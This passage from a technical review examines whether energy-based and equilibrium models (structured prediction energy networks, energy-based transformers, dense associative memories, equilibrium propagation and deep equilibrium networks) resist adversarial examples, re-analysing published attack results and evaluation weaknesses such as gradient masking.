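Corrections of this kind do not make the answer depend more closely on the input. When Gygli and colleagues gave the trained network an average of the horse images with random noise added, the search still produced clean horse silhouettes, because the network has learned what horse masks look like and fills in what the image lacks. This helps when legs are hidden, but it also means that a plausible output is no evidence that the input supports it. On a face-labelling task with less need for such knowledge, the value network was less accurate than a feedforward network (92.4% against 95.4%).

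*Learning Discriminators as Energy Networks in Adversarial Learning* (2018) applies a similar idea to discriminators, networks that score the outputs of another predictor. It trains the discriminator on samples along the search path, then follows the discriminator's gradient to refine the predictions.

### Differentiating through the search, or replacing it

A designer can also treat the search as part of the network. The program records every descent step, compares the final answer with the correct one, and passes the error back through all the steps to the weights. *Structured Prediction in NLP* (2021), a survey, presents this end-to-end training as a remedy for SPENs' difficulties. Its advantage is that the weights adapt to the answer a limited search actually returns. Gygli and colleagues object to the amount of computation, which grows with the number of steps, but do not compare the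 two methods' accuracy. The best measurements of this approach come from the energy-based transformers discussed below.

Tu and Gimpel replaced the descent loop with an inference network A, which takes the input x and directly produces an answer A(x) after being trained to make E(x, A(x)) as low as possible. *An Exploration of Arbitrary-Order Sequence Labeling via Energy-Based Inference Networks* (2020) reports that this gave a better balance of speed, accuracy and search error than gradient descent on the same trained energies. *Learning Energy-Based Approximate Inference Networks for Structured Applications in NLP* (2021) reports a further benefit from starting descent at the network's answer.

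An inference network learns to produce outputs with low energy, so it can also learn to produce false minima. Without the extra descent, it is an ordinary feedforward network at test time, and an attacker can use standard PGD on it without evaluating the energy.

### Energy-based transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applies descent over outputs to language, video and image models. The transformer takes a context, such as the preceding words, and a candidate prediction, and returns one energy for the pair. For language, the candidate is a distribution over some 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It starts as random noise, and gradient descent on the energy refines it.

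The model runs a separate search for each token. Training compares the final prediction with the token that follows and differentiates back through the search, usually over two or three steps. This requires second derivatives, but only their products with vectors, and the compute needed for these grows in proportion to model size. Training pushes descent from random starts to end near the right answer, which pushes the energy surface towards a single bowl around that answer. The method does not search separately for violating outputs.

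Gladstone and colleagues add three regularisers to keep the surface easy to descend beyond these few steps. A replay buffer stores earlier predictions so that training can continue from them, which imitates a longer search. Random noise in each step, as in Langevin dynamics, makes the search visit regions beside the direct path. Training also randomly varies the step size and the number of steps. Most of their experiments on how performance grows with model size and data used a version without any of these regularisers, so those results provide little evidence about long searches.

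To test the regularisers, they removed one at a time and measured how much extra computation improved perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) on bracket-matching problems unlike the training text. In the second column, the model also runs several searches and keeps the prediction with the lowest energy.

| Training version | Gain from more steps | Gain from more steps and choosing the lowest energy |
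|---|---|---|
| All regularisers | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Fixed step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| No random noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Varying the step size is clearly essential. The noise and the replay buffer have a mixed effect. Removing either one more than doubles the gain from more steps alone. They help only when the model also chooses among candidates, and then by only about one or two percentage points.

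On four datasets that differed from the training text, extra computation improved the energy-based model's performance by as much as 29%, with larger gains where the data differed more. A standard transformer uses a fixed amount of computation per token, so it could not improve in this way. The energy-based model also outperformed a standard transformer on three of the four datasets, although the standard transformer had slightly better perplexity on the training distribution. On grade-school mathematics problems, for instance, the energy-based model's perplexity was 43.3, compared with 49.6 for the standard transformer.

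Gladstone and colleagues report that poor choices of step size or number of steps often make training unstable, and that they could not train successfully with more than two or three steps. Training and prediction also take more computation than in a feedforward model. Their largest model had 800 million parameters, which is small for a current language model. The models also perform poorly when one context has many good answers. In small experiments on generating images from captions, they produced blurred images.

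The pressure towards a single well causes the blurring. Suppose that, for the same context, the correct answer is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The random start gives no information about which is correct, so under a squared error the best endpoint from every start is the average, 0. The resulting surface has one well, at 0, which avoids the jumps between wells that an attacker could exploit but makes the stable answer a value that never occurs in the data.

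### When more steps make the answer worse

The loss of 1.47% with a fixed step size shows that a longer search can lower accuracy. For example, suppose each step covers half of the remaining distance to the minimum, the search always starts at 0, and training uses exactly two steps to reach a correct answer of 1. Two steps cover three quarters of the distance, so the training loss is zero when the minimum lies at 1.33. A third step then moves the answer to 1.17, and further steps approach 1.33, so the answer gets worse even though the energy keeps falling.

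If training also uses three or four steps, the model can no longer reach a low loss with a minimum in the wrong place. Random starting points have a similar effect, because the same two steps must then reach the answer from all of them. In this example, training causes the fault without an attacker or a second minimum.

Gladstone and colleagues also found that, for models with less training data, choosing the best of ten candidates occasionally gave a worse result than choosing the best of two. They suspect that the larger set contained a false minimum. The problem diminished as training data increased, and the benefit of ten candidates over two grew. They base their claim that the method avoids adversarial behaviour on this trend, but the claim concerns bad outputs reached by the model's own search on unmanipulated inputs.

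Stopping the search early can be a precaution that takes little compute. Belanger and McCallum stopped once a set share of the test items had converged, which made prediction three times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) suggests that the length of the descent might determine whether a related class of models reaches spurious states, but does not measure this. Early stopping does not keep the search out of false minima close to the starting point, and in the two-label example it would have caused a mistake.

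### False high scores in design problems

The clearest measurements of a search exploiting a learned score come from automated design, which uses only a table of past designs and their results to find, say, a robot body that performs well. A network learns to predict a design's result, and gradient ascent changes the design to raise the prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that such a search easily finds a design that "fools" the model into predicting a high value.

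One task was to choose 60 numbers that describe the body of a simulated ant-like robot, using data on 25,009 past designs. The best design in the data scored 0.565. Plain gradient ascent proposed 128 designs per trial, and the best of these averaged only 0.293 across trials when tested in the simulator. The search had moved from good designs to bad ones while the predicted score rose. But the same method beat the best design in the data on a superconductor task, by 0.518 to 0.399, and on a DNA task, by 0.977 to 0.439.

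Their remedy, the conservative objective model, runs 50 steps of ascent from known designs during training. It then lowers its predictions at the points it reaches and raises them on the known designs, while still training to predict the results. The final search also takes 50 steps and starts from the best known design, so it stays roughly where the correction applies. Across seven tasks, the average normalised score rose from 0.750 for plain ascent to 0.985, though the DNA result fell slightly, to 0.945. Trabucco and colleagues prove that the model does not on average overestimate the designs its search finds, but the proof assumes a sufficiently strong correction and a simplified theory of neural networks.

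They also discuss smoothing the learned function, a common response to adversarial examples, and warn that it may not work when the true function is uneven. A smooth score can still be too high in the wrong place. The same applies to an energy over labels or tokens, although the context x stays fixed and limits which answers fit. In a design problem, the search can change the model's entire input, so the size of these failures there does not directly predict their size in SPENs or energy-based transformers.

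### Attacks on the inputs

Nobody appears to have published an attack on the inputs of SPENs, deep value networks, inference networks or energy-based transformers, so their robustness to an attacker remains unmeasured. The gains on unfamiliar data don't measure it. In one such test, Gladstone and colleagues doubled the noise setting used in training and had an energy-based transformer clean the images. It reached a quality of 23.3 decibels, compared with 19.6 for a diffusion transformer, which removes noise over many steps. But this noise was random, and resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance to an attack.

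An attack would take relatively little compute. With three descent steps per prediction, a 100-step PGD attack that averages over ten random starts needs 3,000 energy gradients per input, plus the backward passes. The full-gradient attack also needs little new code, because training already differentiates through the search and the attacker only has to extend the differentiation to the input x. This gives a gradient for every pixel of an image or video, but for text the attacker must also turn the gradient into a choice among whole tokens, and a per-pixel budget has no direct equivalent.

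Energy-based transformers give unfamiliar text a higher energy than familiar text, and a defender might use this to reject suspicious inputs. An attacker who knows the model can add the final energy to the attack's objective to find an input that produces a wrong answer at low energy. A useful test would also have to report the success of that attack, and repeat it with the model running longer searches than it did in training.

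## Dense associative memories

An associative memory, such as the Hopfield network, stores patterns and restores a whole pattern from a damaged or incomplete copy. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) built a classifier on this principle in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*. Each memory holds an image pattern with label values, and the network fills in the missing label of a new image. Researchers have published tests of this model against adversarial examples, but not of the energy-based transformers or structured prediction networks.

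### Filling in the label

The energy of a state σ, in which every unit is −1 or +1, is

E(σ) = −Σ F(ξ · σ), summed over the stored patterns ξ.

The overlap ξ · σ is the number of units that match the pattern minus the number that don't. The function F raises the overlap to a power n, and in the digit classifiers it also sets negative overlaps to zero. The model is the ordinary Hopfield network when n = 2 and negative overlaps are kept. To update a unit, the network computes the energy for each of the unit's two possible values and keeps the value with the lower energy.

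Krotov and Hopfield's smallest example is exclusive-or, whose output is +1 if two inputs differ and −1 if they are equal. The network has two input units and one output unit, and it stores the four correct combinations. With both inputs fixed at +1 and n = 3, an output of −1 has an overlap of 3 with one stored pattern and −1 with the other three, so the energy is −(27 − 3) = −24. An output of +1 gives overlaps of −3, 1, 1 and 1 and an energy of +24. The network therefore returns −1, which is correct. With n = 2, both outputs have an energy of −12, so the energy does not determine the output.

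For handwritten digits, the network has 784 pixel units and ten label units. It holds the pixels fixed, starts every label unit at −1 and updates each once, with a smooth function that returns a value between −1 and 1. The network predicts the label whose unit has the highest value. Backpropagation learns the 2,000 memories from random starting values, so they are not copies of training images.

A single update involves much less search than the many steps some other networks take to settle. Krotov and Hopfield show that it is almost equivalent to a feedforward network with one hidden layer whose activation function is the derivative of F, with n = 2 corresponding to ReLU units. An attacker can therefore compute gradients in the usual way, and any robustness at higher n has to come from the shape of the energy and the memories learned in training.

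### From many weak matches to one strong match

Switching one label unit changes each overlap by 2, which is small compared with the pixels' contribution. A memory with overlap x therefore influences the label roughly in proportion to the slope of F, which grows as xⁿ⁻¹. For example, an image might have an overlap of 10 with one memory of a "3" and an overlap of 4 with each of twenty memories that favour "8".

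| n | Weight of the strong match | Total weight of the weak matches | Share of the strong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| 3 | 100 | 320 | 24% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 5,120 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 5,242,880 | 99.5% |

The decision changes from "8" to "3" between n = 4 and n = 5. At low n, an attacker can change the decision by slightly raising many weak overlaps, much as many tiny pixel contributions add up in a linear model. At high n, these small increases have almost no effect until one overlap is close to the largest.

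The trained networks show the same shift. At low n, most memories favour three to five different digits and look like fragments of strokes. At n = 30, most look like whole digits or large parts of them, and over 40% favour only one digit. For more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other memory contributes less than 90% as much as the leading one. Krotov and Hopfield call this a transition from features to prototypes.

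When only two memories compete, the label changes where their overlaps with the input are equal. Raising the power n alone makes this change more abrupt but does not move the boundary. A gain in robustness must therefore come from ignoring weak matches or from learning different memories.

Raising the power n also removes false minima from full recall, in which all units may change. Krotov and Hopfield stored 2,000 random patterns in a network of 100 units. Their formula gives an error-free capacity of about 11 patterns for n = 2, 360 for n = 3 and 7,240 for n = 4. The networks with n = 2 and n = 3 could not reconstruct the patterns, whereas with n of 5 or more, all 10,000 random starts ended at a stored pattern. Because the experiment tested recall of random patterns, it doesn't settle how a classifier responds to a manipulated image.

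### The experiments of 2017

*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) compares networks with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST. Their error rates on clean test images were 1.51%, 1.44%, 1.61% and 1.80%, so the high-n networks were only slightly less accurate.

The first experiment started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient descent on the training loss for a chosen digit. With n = 2 or 3, the result was still speckled noise, although the network classified it as the chosen digit. With n = 20 or 30, descent produced recognisable digits, even though the networks had been trained only to classify.

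The second experiment moved a test image to the decision boundary by lowering the loss for the network's second-choice label until it equalled the loss for its first choice. At n = 2 or 3, the image looked like the original with a little speckle. At n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint second digit over it.

In the third experiment, Krotov and Hopfield moved each of the 10,000 test images one step past the decision boundary of one network, then tested the other networks on the altered images. The n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the images made against the n = 2 and n = 3 networks. Images made against the n = 30 network fooled the low-n networks, but Krotov and Hopfield consider this harmless because such images contain features of both digits, so a person might misread many of them too.

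Krotov and Hopfield repeated the transfer test with 1,000 images per network that they had made from noise. The n = 2 network classified its own images with an average confidence of 98.5%, and the n = 3 network also gave them very high confidence. The n = 20 and n = 30 networks gave them about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. They therefore suggest running a high-n network beside a more accurate classifier and rejecting any input that the high-n network classifies with low confidence.

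### Attacks on the high-n network itself

Every network in these experiments, including the one with n = 30, misclassified about 99% of the adversarial images made against it. The procedure guarantees this because it continues until the network's label changes. Most of the remaining 1% were images that the network had originally got wrong and for which its second-choice label was correct. The experiments had no perturbation budget and no reported perturbation sizes, so they provide no robust accuracy to compare with other defences.

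A simple calculation shows why the boundary images look like blends, and why this may not be enough protection. Suppose two prototypes have pixels of −1 or +1 and differ in 150 places. An attacker can move an image identical to the first prototype to the boundary by turning all 150 of those pixels mid-grey, a change of half the pixel range. A less typical image might match the first prototype in 90 of those places and the second in 60. Its overlap with the first is then only 60 higher than its overlap with the second, and shifting the 90 matching pixels by a sixth of the range makes the two equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, that shift is about 0.17, which is within the limit of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same dataset.

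The transfer test is also a weak attack. Its images lie barely past the boundary of the network that produced them, so a network with a slightly different boundary may classify them correctly. A stronger test would push the images further past the boundary, within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It would also transfer images between two separately trained n = 30 networks, since an attacker who knows the design could train a copy. Krotov and Hopfield trained only one network for each n in the transfer table, so the table doesn't include this comparison.

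Standard PGD can fail on these networks because of their training loss. In the 2016 experiments, training at n = 20 and n = 30 worked best with a loss that raised each output error to about the 60th power. If every output is within 0.1 of its target, each term of that loss is at most 10⁻⁶⁰, so PGD would stall on a zero gradient, as it does on the rescaled two-class model. Krotov and Hopfield avoided this problem by lowering the loss for the second-choice label, where the error is large, and by using only the direction of the gradient. Current attacks could use the difference between two label scores before the final smooth function, and an evaluation could report accuracy at several perturbation budgets.

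### How far the claim extends

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, judge that the robustness claim lacks empirical support. This criticism is fair if robustness means accuracy under a white-box attack with a stated budget, but too harsh if taken literally, because the 2017 experiments do support the claims about recognisable minima and limited transfer. The survey itself reports Krotov and Hopfield's observation that higher powers brought more robustness.

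When Krotov and Hopfield replaced the ReLU units of ordinary deep networks with higher powers, the networks resisted adversarial examples better than ReLU networks but worse than the dense associative memories. The activation function alone therefore does not explain the memories' robustness. In the tutorial chapter *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) also warns against extending the robustness finding to arbitrary networks with high-degree activations. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) call for further study of the link between n and resistance to attack.

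Some theory supports the advantage of prototypes. *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) studies a "student" network that must infer a hidden pattern from examples generated by a "teacher" network. When the examples contain little noise, they cluster around the pattern, and the student can recover it by aligning with them. When they are very noisy, each example has almost no overlap with the pattern, so the student must combine weak evidence from many. These two regimes resemble prototypes and features, respectively. A student with a higher power than the teacher can tolerate much more noise, and Thériault and Tantari derive a formula for such a student's robustness to attack.

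The formula supports the idea that networks with more parameters can be more robust. However, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) applies it to attacks that use only a few of the learned weights. A white-box attacker knows all of them, so the result does not predict how robust the MNIST networks would be to PGD.

### Flipping units during recall

Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, examines a different kind of attack, in which an adversary interferes with full recall. The network starts from a partly wrong copy of a stored pattern. In each of ten rounds, the adversary flips a share ρ of all units, choosing among those that are currently correct, and the network then updates every unit once. The predicted limit on the share that the adversary can flip without preventing recall is

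ρ* = (γ − n(n − 1)α) / 2.

Here γ is the starting overlap divided by the number of units N, so γ = 0.6 means 80% of the units are correct. The load α is p/Nⁿ⁻¹, where p is the number of stored patterns. With n = 3, N = 500 and p = 1,250, the load is 0.005 and the predicted limit is (0.6 − 0.03)/2 = 0.285, or about 142 units per round. In simulations with random patterns, recall already failed about half the time at 0.16, or 80 units.

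| Units | Stored patterns | Predicted limit | Measured limit | Stricter prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 0.285 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.270 | 0.140 | 0.072 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.285 | 0.180 | 0.132 |

The formula overstates the tolerance by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. In the last column, (n − 1)β replaces n(n − 1)α, where β is the largest measured overlap between two stored patterns, divided by N. Only this version stayed below the measured limit in all four cases.

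Gaikwad's own recall tests show why 0.285 is too high. With 20% of the units wrong at the start, flipping another 28.5% leaves 48.5% wrong, so the state barely overlaps with the pattern. In separate tests at the same load without an adversary, the network recovered at most 1% of patterns when 46% to 50% of the units were wrong at the start.

The proof contains a much stricter limit. It estimates that each round of updates corrects a share r = 1/n − 2(n − 1)α of the wrong units, which gives the condition ρ < r(1 − γ)/2, or about 0.063 in the first case. The theorem omits the factor 1 − γ, which raises the limit to 0.157, and the appendix uses this version interchangeably with the formula that gives 0.285. The simulations therefore contradict the looser formula but not the stricter condition.

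When an adversary flips units during recall, the stored patterns and the energy surface stay fixed, so later updates can flip the units back. The digit classifier cannot correct changed pixels in this way, because it holds them at the attacker's values and updates only the label units.

The attacks also have different budgets. The adversary here can flip only a limited number of units, though a flip is the largest change a unit can undergo, whereas a per-pixel attack makes a small change to every pixel. The direction of a pixel attack matters greatly, but in Gaikwad's simulations the result depended on how many units were wrong. An adversary that carefully picked the most weakly supported units reached the same measured limits as one that chose less precisely.

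Random patterns are also easier to recall than most real data. When Gaikwad made a third of the patterns resemble one another, recall at a load of 0.01 and 20% corruption fell from 100% to zero. With 100 CIFAR-10 images reduced to black and white, recall succeeded in 53% of trials whether 10% or 30% of the units were wrong. Many of the stored images were not stable minima, so the network could fail to recall them even without an adversary.

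## Networks that settle to an equilibrium

Krotov and Hopfield's digit classifier updates each label unit only once. In another family of networks, the hidden units keep influencing one another until their state stops changing, and that settled state determines the network's answer. A settled state attracts nearby states, so researchers have suggested that such networks resist small changes to an image.

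### Free and nudged settling

Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, gave a method for training these networks. The energy of a state u, which includes input, hidden and output units, is

E(u) = ½ Σ uᵢ² − ½ Σ Wᵢⱼ ρ(uᵢ) ρ(uⱼ) − Σ bᵢ ρ(uᵢ),

where the second sum covers all pairs of different units and ρ converts a unit's value into a firing rate. The connections are symmetric, so signals travel from each layer to the next and back again. The input units stay fixed at the pixel values while the hidden and output units follow the downward slope of the energy until they reach a point where it is zero.

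Training compares two settled states. In the free phase, the network settles without knowing the correct answer. In the nudged phase, the training program adds a small term to the energy, β/2 times the squared distance between the outputs and their targets, and the network settles again nearby. Each weight then changes in proportion to

(1/β) [ρ(uᵢ) ρ(uⱼ) after nudging − ρ(uᵢ) ρ(uⱼ) before nudging].

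As β approaches zero, this becomes gradient descent on the squared error of the free prediction. Updating each connection requires only the values of the two units it joins, which makes the method attractive for low-power analog hardware.

For example, suppose an input of 1 reaches a single output unit through a weight of 0.5, the target is 1 and ρ leaves values unchanged. The free unit settles at 0.5. A nudge with β = 0.1 moves it to 0.5455, so the rule gives a weight change of 0.0455/0.1 = 0.455, whereas the exact gradient gives 0.5. Nudging the free unit away from the target instead, with β = −0.1, moves it to 0.4444. The difference between the two nudged states, divided by 0.2, is 0.505, which reduces the error from 9% to 1%.

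This correction made larger networks possible. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Its test error was 86.64% when trained with nudges in one direction and 11.68% when trained with nudges in both. Backpropagation through time, which differentiates through the recorded settling steps, was only 0.6 percentage points better. Their network updates in discrete steps, sₜ₊₁ = ∂Φ/∂s, and keeps each unit between 0 and 1. Apart from these limits, the update is gradient descent with step size 1 on the energy ½‖s‖² − Φ. Laborieux and colleagues do not prove that the network always settles, but it did in all their experiments.

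### The attractor argument

Settled states are attractors, so if something pushes the units slightly away from one, they move back. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, hypothesise that these attractors and the feedback connections together remove small input perturbations while the network settles. They expect that an attacker needs a larger and more meaningful change to push the network into a different attractor.

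However, disturbing the input differs from disturbing the state because the input enters every step. For example, a unit that updates by s ← 0.9s + x returns to its resting value of 10x after its state is disturbed, but changing x by 0.01 moves that resting value by 0.1. An attacker who alters an image makes this lasting kind of change, which can also move the boundaries between attractors.

Mansingh and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of an "uncertainty exponent" α. Their formula makes the probability that two inputs a distance ε apart reach the same state proportional to εᵅ. As written, this would make identical outcomes less likely as the inputs became more similar. They presumably meant the probability of reaching different states, which is what the exponent normally describes in dynamical systems theory. They leave measuring α to future work. Even a favourable exponent would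 not rule out successful attacks, because it describes typical perturbations and an attacker looks for the worst one.

### The 2024 experiments

The settling network in these experiments has four convolutional layers and a fully connected layer that reads out the class but takes no part in the settling. Mansingh and colleagues compared it with an ordinary convolutional network with the same number of layers, adversarially trained versions of that network, and a small vision transformer. They trained each from five random seeds on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

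They used four attacks:

- PGD differentiates exactly through the settling steps, which makes it a full-gradient attack. It takes 20 iterations, each with a step of one eighth of the budget.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a term that rewards misclassification. It has no fixed perturbation budget.
- Square tries random changes to square patches and needs only the model's outputs. The tests used 600 images from each dataset.
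- AutoAttack combines Square with two self-adjusting versions of PGD and a method called FAB, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes.

On CIFAR-10, the mean score over all attacks and strengths was 0.58 for the settling network, 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.51 for the transformer. Networks adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 scored 0.60 and 0.61. On CIFAR-100, the settling network scored 0.44, the ordinary network 0.33 and the adversarially trained networks 0.45 and 0.46. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the settling and ordinary networks both had an accuracy of 88%, while the adversarially trained networks had accuracies of 82% and 74%.

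### From an average to accuracy at one budget

Accuracy averaged over attack strengths is not robust accuracy, because it depends on which strengths the testers choose. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy at a tiny attack strength and 0% at 8/255, while another has 50% at both. Their means are 45% and 50%. If the testers add a second tiny strength with the same results, the means become 60% and 50%, so the ranking reverses although neither model has changed. Averaging over different attacks also lets a failed attack offset a successful one, whereas a real attacker can choose whichever works.

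Averaging the accuracies that Mansingh and colleagues list for individual attack strengths does not reproduce the means they report. For CIFAR-10, the average accuracy over the four listed strengths of each attack is 0.49 for the settling network and 0.26 for the ordinary one. Including clean accuracy as a fifth strength raises these averages to only about 0.57 and 0.38, so the published means probably include additional weak attacks.

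PGD with an L2 budget gives a clearer comparison on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Clean | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88% | 81% | 31% | 15% | 11% |
| Vision transformer | 85% | 77% | 48% | 36% | 19% |
| Settling network | 88% | 86% | 63% | 44% | 15% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.5 | 82% | 85% | 79% | 71% | 35% |
| Adversarial training, budget 1.0 | 74% | 79% | 76% | 72% | 52% |

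The settling network is clearly more robust than the ordinary one at moderate budgets. The ordinary network's accuracy falls to 44% at a budget of about 0.25 (interpolated between the listed budgets), so the settling network withstands roughly twice the perturbation at that accuracy. But adversarial training is much more effective at a budget of 0.49, and by 1.0 the settling network has lost almost all of its advantage over the ordinary one.

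The adversarially trained networks appear more accurate under the weakest attack than on clean images. A working attack should not raise accuracy, so the tests may have used different conditions, and differences of a few points may mean little.

Attacks with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 give a similar picture:

| Model | Square, CIFAR-10 | Square, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
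| Ordinary network | 13% | 12% | 7% |
| Vision transformer | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Settling network | 47% | 24% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 17% |
| Adversarial training, budget 1.0 | 55% | 38% | 26% |

The settling network comes close to adversarial training only against Square on CIFAR-10. With 600 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about ±4 percentage points, so the difference between 47% and 50% may be chance. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, the settling network leads the ordinary network by 51% to 38% at 1/255, but this advantage disappears at 8/255.

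The published AutoAttack results for the settling network on CIFAR-10 are unreliable. All four are identical to its results under PGD with an L2 budget, even though AutoAttack used per-pixel budgets that allow changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

The C&W results are harder to interpret. With c = 1, the settling network kept 29% accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 8% on CIFAR-10, where its clean accuracy was much higher. A fixed c does not limit how much the attack can change an image, so these figures may partly reflect how well the attack's optimiser worked. Reporting the smallest successful change for each image would make the comparison clearer.

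### How strong the attacks were

Mansingh and colleagues checked whether the robustness came from gradient masking by varying the number of settling steps through which the attacker differentiates. The attack became more successful with more steps and levelled off at about 70, with almost the same results at 60. If a longer chain of steps had made the gradient vanish, the attack should have become weaker. The test shows that further settling would not help the attacker, but not that 20 attack iterations are enough to find the worst perturbation.

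They also cite similar results under PGD and AutoAttack, but the apparent copying error makes the comparison hard to confirm on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 results are more convincing. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 6%, while Square alone reduced it to 24%, so attacks that use gradients worked better than the black-box attack. Severe gradient masking usually produces the opposite result.

Units at their limits could still cause some masking. Scellier and Bengio point out that a saturated unit barely responds to outside input. The 2024 network builds on the architecture of Laborieux and colleagues, in which each unit lies between 0 and 1, and a unit stuck at either limit may pass on little or no gradient. Mansingh and colleagues do not report how many units are saturated, the results of PGD runs with many more iterations and restarts, or attacks with images made against other networks.

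Stronger attacks often change such results considerably. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts an evaluation of 49 defences. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the defenders had reported, and in eight cases the difference exceeded 30 percentage points.

The comparison also does not isolate why the settling network did better, because the ordinary network has no feedback, learns by a different method and uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values after each convolutional layer. Laborieux and colleagues also trained their settling architecture with backpropagation through time. Attacking a network trained this way would help separate the effect of settling from that of the training rule, but Mansingh and colleagues did not run this control.

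### Fixed points without an energy

A deep equilibrium model, or DEQ, also looks for a state that its own update leaves unchanged:

z* = f(z*, x).

Here f is a neural network layer and z is the hidden state. An update follows the slope of an energy only if each pair of units influence each other equally, which symmetric connections ensure. Deep equilibrium models (DEQs) don't need this symmetry, so their updates may not lower any energy. They usually find the equilibrium z* with a numerical root-finder such as Broyden's method, which uses previous steps to estimate how to adjust the state.

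At an exact fixed point, calculus gives the sensitivity of the state to the image:

dz*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x.

For the unit s ← 0.9s + x, the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, as before. It saves memory because the program does not need to store every step of the search. An attacker can also use it to compute a gradient, which is correct only if the solver has reached a fixed point.

In *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021) attacked DEQs with an L2 budget of 1. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy from 78.47% to 2.38%. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 37.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 54.91%. Later papers, including one by Mansingh and colleagues, cite these results as evidence against the expectation that fixed points resist small perturbations.

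Gurumurthy and colleagues also developed an attack that uses the same kind of search as the classifier. It updates the hidden state, the gradient estimate and the perturbation together, so the attacker doesn't have to solve for a new fixed point after every change to the image. On a normally trained MNIST model, this attack lowered accuracy to 65.88%, compared with 80.1% under PGD. In a separate timing test, it found an adversarial example in 1.4 seconds instead of 4.4.

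### When the solver misleads the attack

Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, examined how DEQs can appear robust when they are not. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained DEQ had 92.53% clean accuracy but 0% under a standard 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, so its fixed point gave no useful protection.

The results for one adversarially trained DEQ were more misleading. It used eight solver iterations to find the state and seven to calculate the gradient. Its accuracy was 78.24% on clean inputs, 79.97% under 10-step PGD with gradients from the fixed-point formula, and 80.10% when the same attack ran for 1,000 steps. But when Yang and colleagues calculated the gradient by differentiating through a few extra update steps, 10-step PGD reduced accuracy to 37.07%. Square, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 5.95%.

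The solver had not found a fixed point. After each step, the state and its update still differed by more than 75% of the update's size, so the formula gave the wrong gradient. More attack steps could not correct this, so a long PGD run alone is not enough to rule out gradient masking. The attack on the equilibrium propagation network avoids this particular error by differentiating through the actual settling steps.

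An attacker may also need to target states before the final one. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that stops the solver early and classifies the intermediate state. The DEQ used up to 50 iterations for the state and 50 for the gradient. Its accuracy with this defence was 75.25% under an attack that used a gradient from the final state, but 12.44% under an attack that estimated gradients at intermediate states. The defence had seemed robust because the first attack targeted a different state from the one the classifier used.

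Averaging the states along the solver's path was a better defence. The following table compares adversarially trained DEQs that use this defence with adversarially trained feedforward networks of similar sizes. The DEQ figures are the lowest accuracies from several versions of each attack.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
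| Large DEQ | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Extra-large DEQ | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues describe DEQs as competitive with the feedforward networks or slightly more robust. However, AutoAttack is weaker than simple PGD against both DEQs, so comparing only the AutoAttack results favours them. Under the stronger attack for each network, the DEQs are slightly less robust at both sizes (47.12% against 48.51%, and 51.70% against 52.19%). The normally trained DEQ had no robustness, so the robustness in this table depends mainly on adversarial training.

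### Limits on how far the fixed point moves

Unlike DEQs in general, monotone DEQs restrict the layer to guarantee that a fixed point exists and that a suitable solver converges to it. In the strongly monotone case, moving the state by any distance d changes z − f(z, x) by at least md in the direction of the move, for some positive m. This condition plays the same role as strong convexity but does not require an energy. If a unit change in x alters f by at most K, then under this condition it moves the fixed point by at most K/m.

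This limit, the slope of the output layer and the margin between the class scores together give a certificate. The certificate applies to the exact fixed point, so it must also allow for the error that remains when the solver stops.

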